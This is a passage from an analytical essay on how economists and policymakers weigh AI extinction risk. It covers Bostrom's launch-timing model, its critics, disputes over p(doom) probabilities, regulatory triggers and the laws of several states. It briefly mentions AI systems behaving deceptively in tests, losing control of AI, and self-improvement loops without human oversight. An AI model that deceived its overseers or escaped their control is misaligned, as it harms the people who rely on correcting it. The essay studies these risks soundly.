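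Medical benefits raise the acceptable risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does for someone who is rich and highly risk-averse. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk goes back up to about 25%, even with strong risk aversion. A rough calculation gives the same figure. Suppose people die at a rate of 1% a year and discount the future by another 1%. Their remaining life is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. If the death rate falls to 0.5%, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Giving up a certain 50 years for a gamble on 67 makes sense if the chance of surviving the gamble is at least 75%. This calculation doesn't involve consumption, so risk aversion about consumption makes little difference.

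Jones's simplest model ignores growth that would happen without AI and any safety progress made while waiting. Houlden added both in 2024. If people will get rich anyway, AI only brings the wealth forward, which justifies less risk. Safety progress makes a pause more attractive and can also increase the eventual benefits of AI. If a pause cut the annual risk from 1.5% to 0.5%, a society with a risk aversion of 3 should afterwards run the AI for almost six years instead of six months.

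Growiec and Prettner, whose scenarios range from abundance to extinction, find that the typical person in their model would in some cases rather not develop transformative AI at all. Jones's results suggest this is because extra consumption can raise the well-being of fairly risk-averse people only up to a limit. When the benefits of AI are mostly extra consumption, a modest risk of extinction can therefore outweigh them.

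### Harm that nobody can undo

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) also applies to irreversible harms less severe than extinction. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may prove damaging, and some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually.

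Suppose, for example, that a technology can't be withdrawn once adopted. It is worth $1 trillion a year for 30 years if it is safe, and does $200 trillion of permanent damage if it isn't. The chance that it is safe is 90%. Adopting it today has an expected value of $27 trillion minus $20 trillion, or $7 trillion. But if a year's wait would reveal whether it is safe, society could wait and then adopt it only if it were, which has an expected value of 90% of $29 trillion, or about $26 trillion.

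Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth in the technology can justify slower adoption, even though larger benefits are usually seen as a reason to hurry. These results depend on learning something while waiting, but some of the dangers of superintelligence may not appear until the system exists.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

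Bostrom (2026), a philosopher better known for urging caution, reaches the most permissive results. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who is already dying. He says that people who liken it to Russian roulette forget that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly of causes that much better medicine might prevent.

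His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

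(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If success adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60, the limit is 33%.

The 97% figure is sensitive to assumptions about discounting, better quality of life and *diminishing returns* to lifespan, meaning that a tenth century of life is worth less than a first. The paper's appendices give formulas for each of these, which produce the following limits for the same now-or-never choice.

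| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Success gives 1,400 years | 97% |
| Success gives 60 years | 33% |
| 1,400 years, discounting the future at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, and life after success is twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with mild diminishing returns to lifespan | 61% |

A 3% discount rate, which economists would consider ordinary, more than halves the limit, because it makes distant centuries nearly worthless while leaving the danger of dying soon at full weight. The last row uses a risk aversion of 0.26, which Bostrom takes from studies of how people value extra years of life. With a risk aversion of 1 or more, the same formula makes immediate death infinitely bad and rules out an immediate launch however small the risk, much as Weitzman's utility function did for climate change.

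Another assumption is that everyone receives the treatment. If only a tenth of humanity received it and the rest still had 40 years to live, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the undiscounted limit would fall from 97% to 77%.

### How long to wait

Another option is to launch advanced AI later. Safety research could make a later launch less dangerous, but people would go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom assumes the risk starts at some level and falls by a fixed fraction each year, then looks for the launch date that maximizes people's expected lifespan.

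Suppose the risk that launching advanced AI kills everyone starts at 50%, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting is clearly worth it, because it removes five percentage points of risk, while each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. The gains shrink as the risk falls. After 9.4 years, the risk is about 19%, and another year would remove only two points. The chance of dying during that year would offset this gain, since it is also about two points after allowing for the chance that the launch would have failed anyway. The best time to launch is therefore after 9.4 years.

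These are some of the optimal delays given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting.

| Yearly reduction in remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
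| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader who reprogrammed the model found the mistake, and the formula in the appendix agrees with the reader.)

In the model, an early launch is optimal if safety progress is either very fast or very slow. Fast progress soon makes the risk small, so further waiting gains little, while slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify delaying benefits that people alive now might not live to receive. Long delays are optimal only at intermediate rates of progress. For an initial risk of 50%, the optimal delay is at most ten years at any rate of progress, and launching at once is optimal if safety work removes less than about 2.3% of the remaining risk a year.

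That last result should give anyone pause, since it favors accepting a 50% chance of human extinction over waiting. Two people who both put the risk at 50% will also disagree by nearly a decade about how long to wait if one expects safety work to remove 1% of the risk each year and the other expects 10%. There are surveys on the level of risk but hardly any evidence about how quickly safety work reduces it.

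Changing the initial risk has a more regular effect. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, immediate launch is the best choice in the model at any initial risk below 19%. Above that level, each doubling of the risk adds 6.6 years to the delay. The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both far below 19%, so immediate launch is best under either estimate.

Discounting at 3% lengthens many of the delays. With safety improving by 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years for an initial risk of 50%, and from 14 to 76 years for an initial risk of 80%. If safety never improves, a 50% risk is no longer worth taking. Discounting hardly matters when progress is fast. At 50% a year, the best delay for a 50% risk stays at 3.9 years. If life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, many of the delays shrink again, and the 29-year delay returns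 to zero.

### When the system already exists

Safety research probably won't proceed at a steady rate. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and hope that the results carry over. Afterwards they can test AGI itself, and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers run out of easier problems.

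In one of his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then at 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. The risk roughly halves in the first 1.3 years. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. These figures include the 3% discount rate, the doubled quality of life and the mild diminishing returns. The best pause tends to fall near one of these two lengths because he assumes that progress slows at those points.

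If a pause is most useful late in development, it can make sense to reach that stage quickly. Suppose AGI is five years away by default, safety work removes only 5% of the risk a year until then, and the risk today is 20%. The best plan in the model is to get AGI immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it. He summarizes this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

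Testing can help too. In another version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, and the system takes a pass-or-fail test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk slightly. Expected wellbeing goes up in both, though never by more than 4%, partly because he assumes the tests are crude. The advantage disappears if developers launch regardless of the results.

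The delays above are for an average person, but the best delay depends on how long someone has left to live. By the formula in the paper's appendix, if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone with eight years left should want an immediate launch at any risk up to 54%. For someone with sixty years left, the limit is 13%, and if the risk starts at 50%, they should want to wait almost thirteen years. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to people who are badly off, many of whom are old or sick, would favour an earlier launch. He considers and rejects one argument for a later launch, that life beyond seventy or so adds little.

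### Ten million years or five months

In a 2003 essay on "astronomical waste", Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though he estimated that every second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies means the loss of at least ten trillion potential human lives. His reason was that galaxies last for billions of years. If civilization could last a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a hundredth of that time, or ten million years of delay.

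In the 2026 model, if the risk is low and only people now alive count, cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years of expected life per person, while a year's delay takes away about 34. A one-point reduction therefore justifies waiting about five months, about 24 million times less than the 2003 figure.

His conclusion reversed because he changed whose interests he counted, while his view of the danger and the logic stayed the same. He had already written in the 2003 essay that someone who cares only about existing people has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age first. On an impersonal view, a person's death before the launch is a loss, but humanity goes on and the launch can still happen, whereas on a person-affecting view it matters that a later launch can't benefit the person who died.

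Even the impersonal view doesn't favour waiting for ever, since something else might destroy civilization first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers it could protect us from. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the AI risk by no more than the risk that something else destroys civilization during that year. If the other dangers amount to 0.1% a year and safety work removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, that happens once the AI risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20%. Bostrom's model, with the same starting risk and rate of progress, gives a wait of eight months.

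So two people could agree on every probability and still differ by nearly three decades on how long to wait. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish actors should accept even more risk. One worrying implication is that spreading safety techniques could sometimes raise the total risk by making a gamble attractive to people who would otherwise have held off.

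Most people are probably somewhere between the two views, and even a little concern for the future can change the answer. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and 10% progress, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008. None of the combinations of risk and progress that the reader tried still favoured an immediate launch.

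### What the critics say is missing

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the paper reckless. He objects that it counts only people alive today and looks almost entirely at their wellbeing, when what they want may be quite different. If you asked an ordinary person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he thinks they would not say 95%, or even 1%. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a step, and complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. (In the paper's tables, an immediate launch at 95% comes out best only where safety never improves and people do not discount the future, so it is not a fair picture of the whole paper.)

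Jan Kulveit similarly argued on LessWrong that a count of healthy years leaves out things people care about. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for family might roughly cancel out, since love for one's children is a reason to wait and love for one's parents is a reason to hurry. He said the desire for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside and might never write.

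The model gives no weight to what happens after today's people are gone, which is a large omission. Another reader answered that people don't show much concern for the distant future in how they save, vote or have children, and cited a survey in which participants, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom likewise argued that governments behave more as if they were serving current citizens than all possible future people. Both points are reasonable, but they support giving the distant future little weight rather than none, and the 10% calculation shows how much depends on setting that weight to zero.

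Others complained about the choice of alternatives. One reader observed that the paper models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance that medicine will extend lives substantially without superintelligence. If ordinary research raised average remaining life to 100 years, the best delay for a 20% risk with 10% progress would rise from eight months to almost nine years. Bostrom does include cases in which the death rate falls before launch, and agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could make the best launch date considerably later. In the discussion he added that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counted as another reason to pause late rather than early. The paper also leaves out outcomes that might be worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI, and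 counting them would favour a longer delay.

The most uncomfortable objection concerns a footnote that allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity killed. Then a policy that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years is just as good as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Hardly anybody would accept such a policy. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, that a rise doesn't make the risk acceptable, and that picking people to kill may be wrong for other reasons. But as the reader said, the all-or-nothing gamble is arguably worse, since the 3% could at least rebuild.

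Bostrom told his critics that he is working out what one moral view implies, and that it isn't the view he would endorse all things considered. He also states in the paper that it does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls this a deniability clause. He has a point about the presentation, because the abstract describes even high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting" and a policy slogan appears near the end. In the version on Bostrom's website, it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while in the LessWrong version this only "becomes plausible". The paper is still useful as a conditional argument, because it shows that anyone who rejects its conclusion must either care about more than the lifespans of living people or doubt that AI would lengthen them much.

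### How a pause could backfire

All these models treat the launch date as something that one person can set. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a real pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause might come too early, seem pointless, and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. The work may move into military programmes with less oversight if the rules exempt national security, or to the least cooperative countries if the rules bind only some. Computer chips and algorithms might go on improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends and nobody has had time to adapt. Enforcement could require a dangerous concentration of power, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

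He thinks the danger depends on who pauses. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to take extra precautions. This kind of pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when the others catch up, but it may last only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more risk of bureaucracy and militarization. A worldwide ban with inspections might prevent the work from moving elsewhere, but it is also the hardest to lift because development would have stopped everywhere.

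A critic on LessWrong replied that many items on the list describe pauses that fail, and so aren't arguments against a pause that works. The critic added that a real global pause would end when there was agreement that it was safe to go on, or agreement to take the risk. That is a fair description of the goal, but a government deciding whether to attempt a pause can't be sure it will succeed, so it should account for the chance of failure.

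The chance that a pause becomes permanent can by itself decide whether the pause is worthwhile. Without discounting, the 1.3-year pause that roughly halves a 20% risk raises expected remaining life from 1,120 years to about 1,215. If the pause became a permanent ban, expected remaining life would be only 40 years. The pause is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of its becoming permanent is below about 8%. On an impersonal view that treats a permanent ban as the loss of humanity's long-term future, the limit is about 11%. The two views nearly agree on this limit, although they differed by decades on how long to wait. Someone who thinks humanity would have a good future even under a permanent ban could accept a much higher chance of one.

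## Using disputed probabilities in policy

Every model so far requires a probability, and a government that acted on that probability would have to tell the public where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no government can do this for extinction by AI. They object to the state's use of such forecasts because a state in a liberal democracy owes people a reason they could accept before it restricts what they may do. They don't object to the forecasts as academic work or as a guide for companies.

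### Can anyone justify the number?

Insurers justify their risk estimates with past cases. An insurer's estimate of your accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it compares you with, which is good enough for setting premiums. People have suggested comparing extinction by AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

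A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rarer large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. No theory as well tested covers technological progress or how governments will respond to it.

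The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The $5 trillion measure breaks even at about 1.5%, which is within that range, so a government could cite a respectable expert whether it adopted the measure or rejected it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't show which forecasters to trust, because it wouldn't reveal whether they exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling them apart would take about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

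That claim is too strong. Very few events in the example are highly improbable, and the two forecasters answer different questions. If both instead forecast the same 300 events, each with a true chance of one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. The second forecaster's figures imply only a 5% chance of that result, so it would favour the first by a factor of about 20. But this test would not show that skill at forecasting other highly improbable events carries over to AI, so the lack of comparable cases is still a problem.

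They suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to enter the field or take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. One popular rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so they think a forecaster with a range in mind should report the upper end. In a footnote, they explain more accurately that the forecaster does best to report the mean of the range. The mean may look inflated, but it is the right number for an expected-value calculation.

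### Do bad numbers favour doing nothing?

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that governments should prefer policies compatible with a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean.

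In one example, a skeptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and a second forecaster puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The skeptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second forecaster gives it an 80% chance and would raise his estimate only to 10.2%. Comparing these numbers shows where the two disagree and which event would bring their estimates proportionally closer.

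A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of extinction, already gives a one in 100,000 chance of extinction. This is inconsistent with the original estimate of one in a million, which is ten times lower. The error somewhat supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if extinction had just been called "very unlikely".

She also points to the war in Ukraine, which had no obvious set of past cases either. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it began, while some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. But forecasters could follow troop movements day by day and soon learned whether they were right.

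Numbers don't always make communication clearer. Lina Khan, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Hickman's reply also doesn't answer the point about legitimacy. A government could publish its 10% estimate and all the reasoning behind it, and citizens who rejected the estimate would still have no evidence that could settle the matter. Probabilities help identify what people disagree about, but that isn't enough to justify a ban.

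One reader of the 2024 essay argued that probabilities are useless here because AI has no baseline. We can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody does anything about them, but companies make their AI systems controllable as an ordinary part of selling them. This would be a good objection to using p(doom) to measure how dangerous AI is in itself, but it doesn't apply to a decision about a treaty. That decision only requires comparing the world with the treaty to the world without it, and both include whatever the companies would do anyway.

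Another reader, Aryeh Englander, objected that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and a policy that helps when the risk is negligible should also help when the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but building a dangerous system also exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. If a disputed belief that the risk is high doesn't entitle the state to restrict a company, people could fairly ask why a disputed belief that it is low entitles the company to expose them to it.

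In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor added that the rest of the calculation is as uncertain as the probabilities, since nobody can reliably estimate the value of the benefits lost when a policy restricts AI. They softened their position somewhat in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), accepting that precaution is sometimes warranted. They ask for a stronger justification when a measure acts on harm that has not yet occurred, burdens companies for what other people might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. That justification presumably includes some reason to think the harm is likely.

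### Precaution and the worst case

Several decision rules are meant to require less information about probabilities. One strong version of the *precautionary principle* requires supporters of an activity that might cause a catastrophe to show that it is safe before they go ahead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks too, so this version, applied consistently, forbids every option, including the precaution.

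Precautionary restrictions on AI can themselves cause harm. Software developers use language models to find security holes before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if the law made models useless for this, defenders would lose a tool and determined attackers would train their own models. A ban could also delay medical treatments. Supporters of the precautionary principle can keep it from forbidding everything by limiting it to the gravest harms with a credible mechanism. But "credible" then implies a probability threshold, and the dispute about p(doom) returns as a dispute about whether AI meets it.

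*Maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, can't rank AI policies without some judgment about probability, because extinction is possible under all of them and their worst outcomes are therefore equally bad. Even under a ban, developers might cheat, or an engineered disease might kill everyone while the ban holds. The rule can favor one policy only if somebody leaves out the outcomes that seem too far-fetched. Lashkari suggested that a government might judge each policy by the worst *probability* it considers plausible. This avoids the tie, but somebody still has to decide which probabilities are plausible.

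### Measures that do well across a range

A more promising approach is to look for policies that do reasonably well under every estimate. Suppose a government can't decide whether the risk of extinction is one in a million, the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%. It can do nothing, buy the $100 billion programme that cuts the risk by a tenth, or impose a ban that halves the risk but costs $20 trillion in lost growth. The table gives the net benefit of each option, counting only American lives, valued at $10 million each. The last column gives each option's largest *regret*, the most its net benefit could fall short of the best option's at the same level of risk.

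| Policy | Risk of 1 in a million | 0.38% | 3% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | $31 trillion |
| $100 billion programme | −$0.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $10.1 trillion | $20.9 trillion |
| Ban | −$20 trillion | −$13.5 trillion | $31 trillion | $20 trillion |

The programme loses little if the risk is tiny and gains a lot otherwise, so most people would call it robust. Yet a government that wanted to minimise its largest regret would narrowly choose the ban. If the highest estimate were 2.9% instead of 3%, it would choose the programme. A government that judged each policy only at the highest estimate would prefer the ban whenever that estimate was above about 1.5%. Neither rule requires knowing how likely each estimate is to be right, but both depend heavily on the top of the range, where the evidence is weakest.

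Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend favoring robust policies, which stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions are wrong. They list several "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, reports of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and funding for research on AI risks. Better security for hospitals and power grids also qualifies. It would cost a lot, but ordinary criminals attack hospitals too, so some of the spending would be worthwhile even if AI added no danger. How much more to spend depends on how much danger AI adds.

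They also recommend some policies that are not robust in this sense. They think openly releasing AI models would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously for now and to be ready to change course. This advice is sensible only if superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The recommendation therefore depends on a judgement of how likely that is, although they give no figure.

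### Keeping options open

A government could put off the costly decisions while preparing to make them quickly. *Radical Optionality* proposes building the capacity to govern very powerful AI before anyone knows which rules will be needed. For example, a government could train inspectors and hire technical staff now without deciding whether to restrict AI. If the danger never appears, it will have wasted some salaries, a much smaller loss than a needless ban would cause.

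The proposal first assumes a "real possibility" that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. This is a claim about likelihood, but a fairly weak one. If hiring the staff costs $1 billion, people who put the chance of transformative AI at 10% and at 60% could both support the proposal, but someone who put it at one in a million probably could not.

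Waiting also works only if the evidence arrives before the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if nobody yet knows whether it is really zero and further research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements soon settled the question, years before the possible impact. Narayanan and Kapoor also classify catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their treatment of speculative risks as a separate category.

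Waiting may be riskier with AI than it was with the asteroid. Astronomers knew when the asteroid would arrive and how their measurements would improve. With AI, the clearest evidence of misalignment might come from a system that is already hard to stop, and some AI systems have behaved deceptively in tests. How long a government can safely wait therefore depends on how likely it is to get a clear warning in time, and forecasters disagree about that too.

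### Triggers

A *trigger* is a rule that requires a precaution when something observable happens, such as a serious incident or a high score on a test of dangerous abilities. Sixteen AI developers made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks listing the capabilities that would lead them to tighten security or pause deployment. People who disagree about p(doom) can agree on the same trigger because each side expects the evidence to support its view.

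Setting a trigger still requires an estimate of how common dangerous models are. Suppose a test catches 95% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, about two thirds of the alarms are real. If one in a hundred is dangerous, only about one sixth are real. A pause after each alarm may be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, even though the test's error rates are the same. An incident is harder to dispute than a test score, but a rule based on incidents takes effect only after someone has been hurt.

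The choice of what to measure is also disputed. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring AI ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

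There is more agreement about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that his view of AI as a normal technology holds unless there is a discontinuity of this kind, and that he is not very worried about one. In September 2026, however, he wrote that a fully closed loop, with no human oversight, is arguably a better target for regulation than superintelligence, computing power or levels of harm. OpenAI had just said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do it safely. Two years earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had told governments to reject restrictions on AI development. Narayanan still doubts that superintelligence is near, but he and people with a high p(doom) could now support the same rule for different reasons.

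### Thresholds stated as probabilities

Phrases like "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon are hard to enforce consistently, so some researchers want to replace them with numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to do this. It covers misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, along with some cases of losing control of AI, but does not estimate p(doom).

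One proposal starts with a specific scenario, such as criminals attacking a company's network. Analysts estimate how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed at each step and how much damage a successful attack does. They base these estimates on historical data, then ask experts how an AI system with a given test score would change each one. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

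The other proposal uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones leading to it. The network includes defences as well as attacks, and calculates the probability that a threat exceeds a preset limit. Exceeding the limit could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

Both methods need inputs that nobody knows well. Suppose a regulator bans the sale of any AI system that gives attackers more than a 10% chance of completing a five-step attack. A system that gives them a 60% chance at each step may be sold, because the whole attack succeeds 7.8% of the time. At 65% per step, the attack succeeds 11.6% of the time and the system is banned. No expert can reliably tell 60% from 65%. Jackson and colleagues warn that small changes in assumptions can lead to large differences in results when data are scarce.

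Most current models treat the steps of an attack as independent, which was probably the mistake in Nate Silver's forecast about Trump. But a system that writes good malicious code is probably also good at hiding it. If a system is equally likely to give attackers a 90% chance at every step or a 30% chance at every step, the average chance per step is 60%. A five-step attack would then succeed about 30% of the time, compared with 7.8% if the steps were independent.

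A risk model also covers only the scenarios its analysts thought to include, so the workshop's participants saw many current estimates as lower bounds. A safety limit needs an upper bound. A low total might mean that a system is safe or that the analysts missed its most dangerous use. Some researchers save money by using language models in place of human experts, but then AI systems are judging the danger of AI systems.

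Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, as engineers do with flood models, because no such catastrophe has happened. Researchers can still test parts of the model, for example by giving novice hackers an AI system in a controlled trial and measuring how much better they do. One proposal is for people who build risk models to list their assumptions and revisit them when a much stronger AI system comes out, instead of waiting for an annual review.

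The report's most useful suggestion may be to run several imperfect models and see whether they rank the available measures in the same order. If they do, they can help a government choose between measures even when they disagree too much to show how much it should spend. Suppose one model puts yearly damage at $1 billion and another at $100 billion, and in both, better screening would prevent 30% of the damage and staff training 10%. If the two measures cost the same, screening is the better choice whichever model is right. But if screening costs $2 billion a year, whether it is worth buying depends on the model. It would prevent $300 million of damage a year under the first, less than it costs, and $30 billion under the second, fifteen times its cost.

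### What the new laws require

The AI laws that American states have passed mostly avoid the problem. Legislators can support both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act without accepting any particular probability of catastrophe. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but gives them 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

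The numbers in California's law describe the size of a harm rather than its probability. Jackson and colleagues summarize the law's definition of catastrophic risk as a risk that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Harm on that scale is far less severe than extinction and far more likely. The 2026 expert panel gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, which is about 4% a year if the risk is steady.

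Suppose, for illustration, that complying with such a law costs the industry $100 million a year. If each disaster does $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is $4 billion a year, and the law breaks even if it prevents one disaster in forty. If a typical disaster instead kills 50 people and does little other damage, the expected loss is only about $20 million a year, and preventing every disaster would not cover the cost of compliance. So the case for the law doesn't require a risk of extinction, but it still depends on how bad the more ordinary disasters are.

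If the risk turns out to be small, these laws will have required some paperwork and perhaps led to some embarrassing disclosures. They may not do much about a large risk. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. Incident reports could be useful in either case, because forecasters could check their estimates against a record of smaller harms.

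The European Union comes closer to requiring a probability. The code of practice for its AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. The code doesn't define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which ones qualify.

### Pacing the frontier

Leading developers also began to discuss slowing themselves down. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level are created. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, which would need the other leading labs to join and a credible way to prove they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think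 this was a genuine call to slow down. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown himself, describing the exponential growth of AI as a "warning sign" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a plan for legislation and a delay in training Anthropic's next model. The company had put off the training by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security first, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

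Amodei has given p(doom) figures, but his argument for the delay doesn't depend on one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right that the effect of an action matters more than the baseline risk, but his argument also needs evidence that these particular actions reduce the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

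Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Even that could be valuable if the risk is high enough. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, another two and a half days of research would remove about 0.07% of it. If the risk of extinction is 1%, that reduction is worth about $25 billion, again counting only Americans at $10 million each. If the risk is one in a million, the reduction is worth about $2.5 million, which is probably less than a large AI company loses by finishing a model six weeks late.

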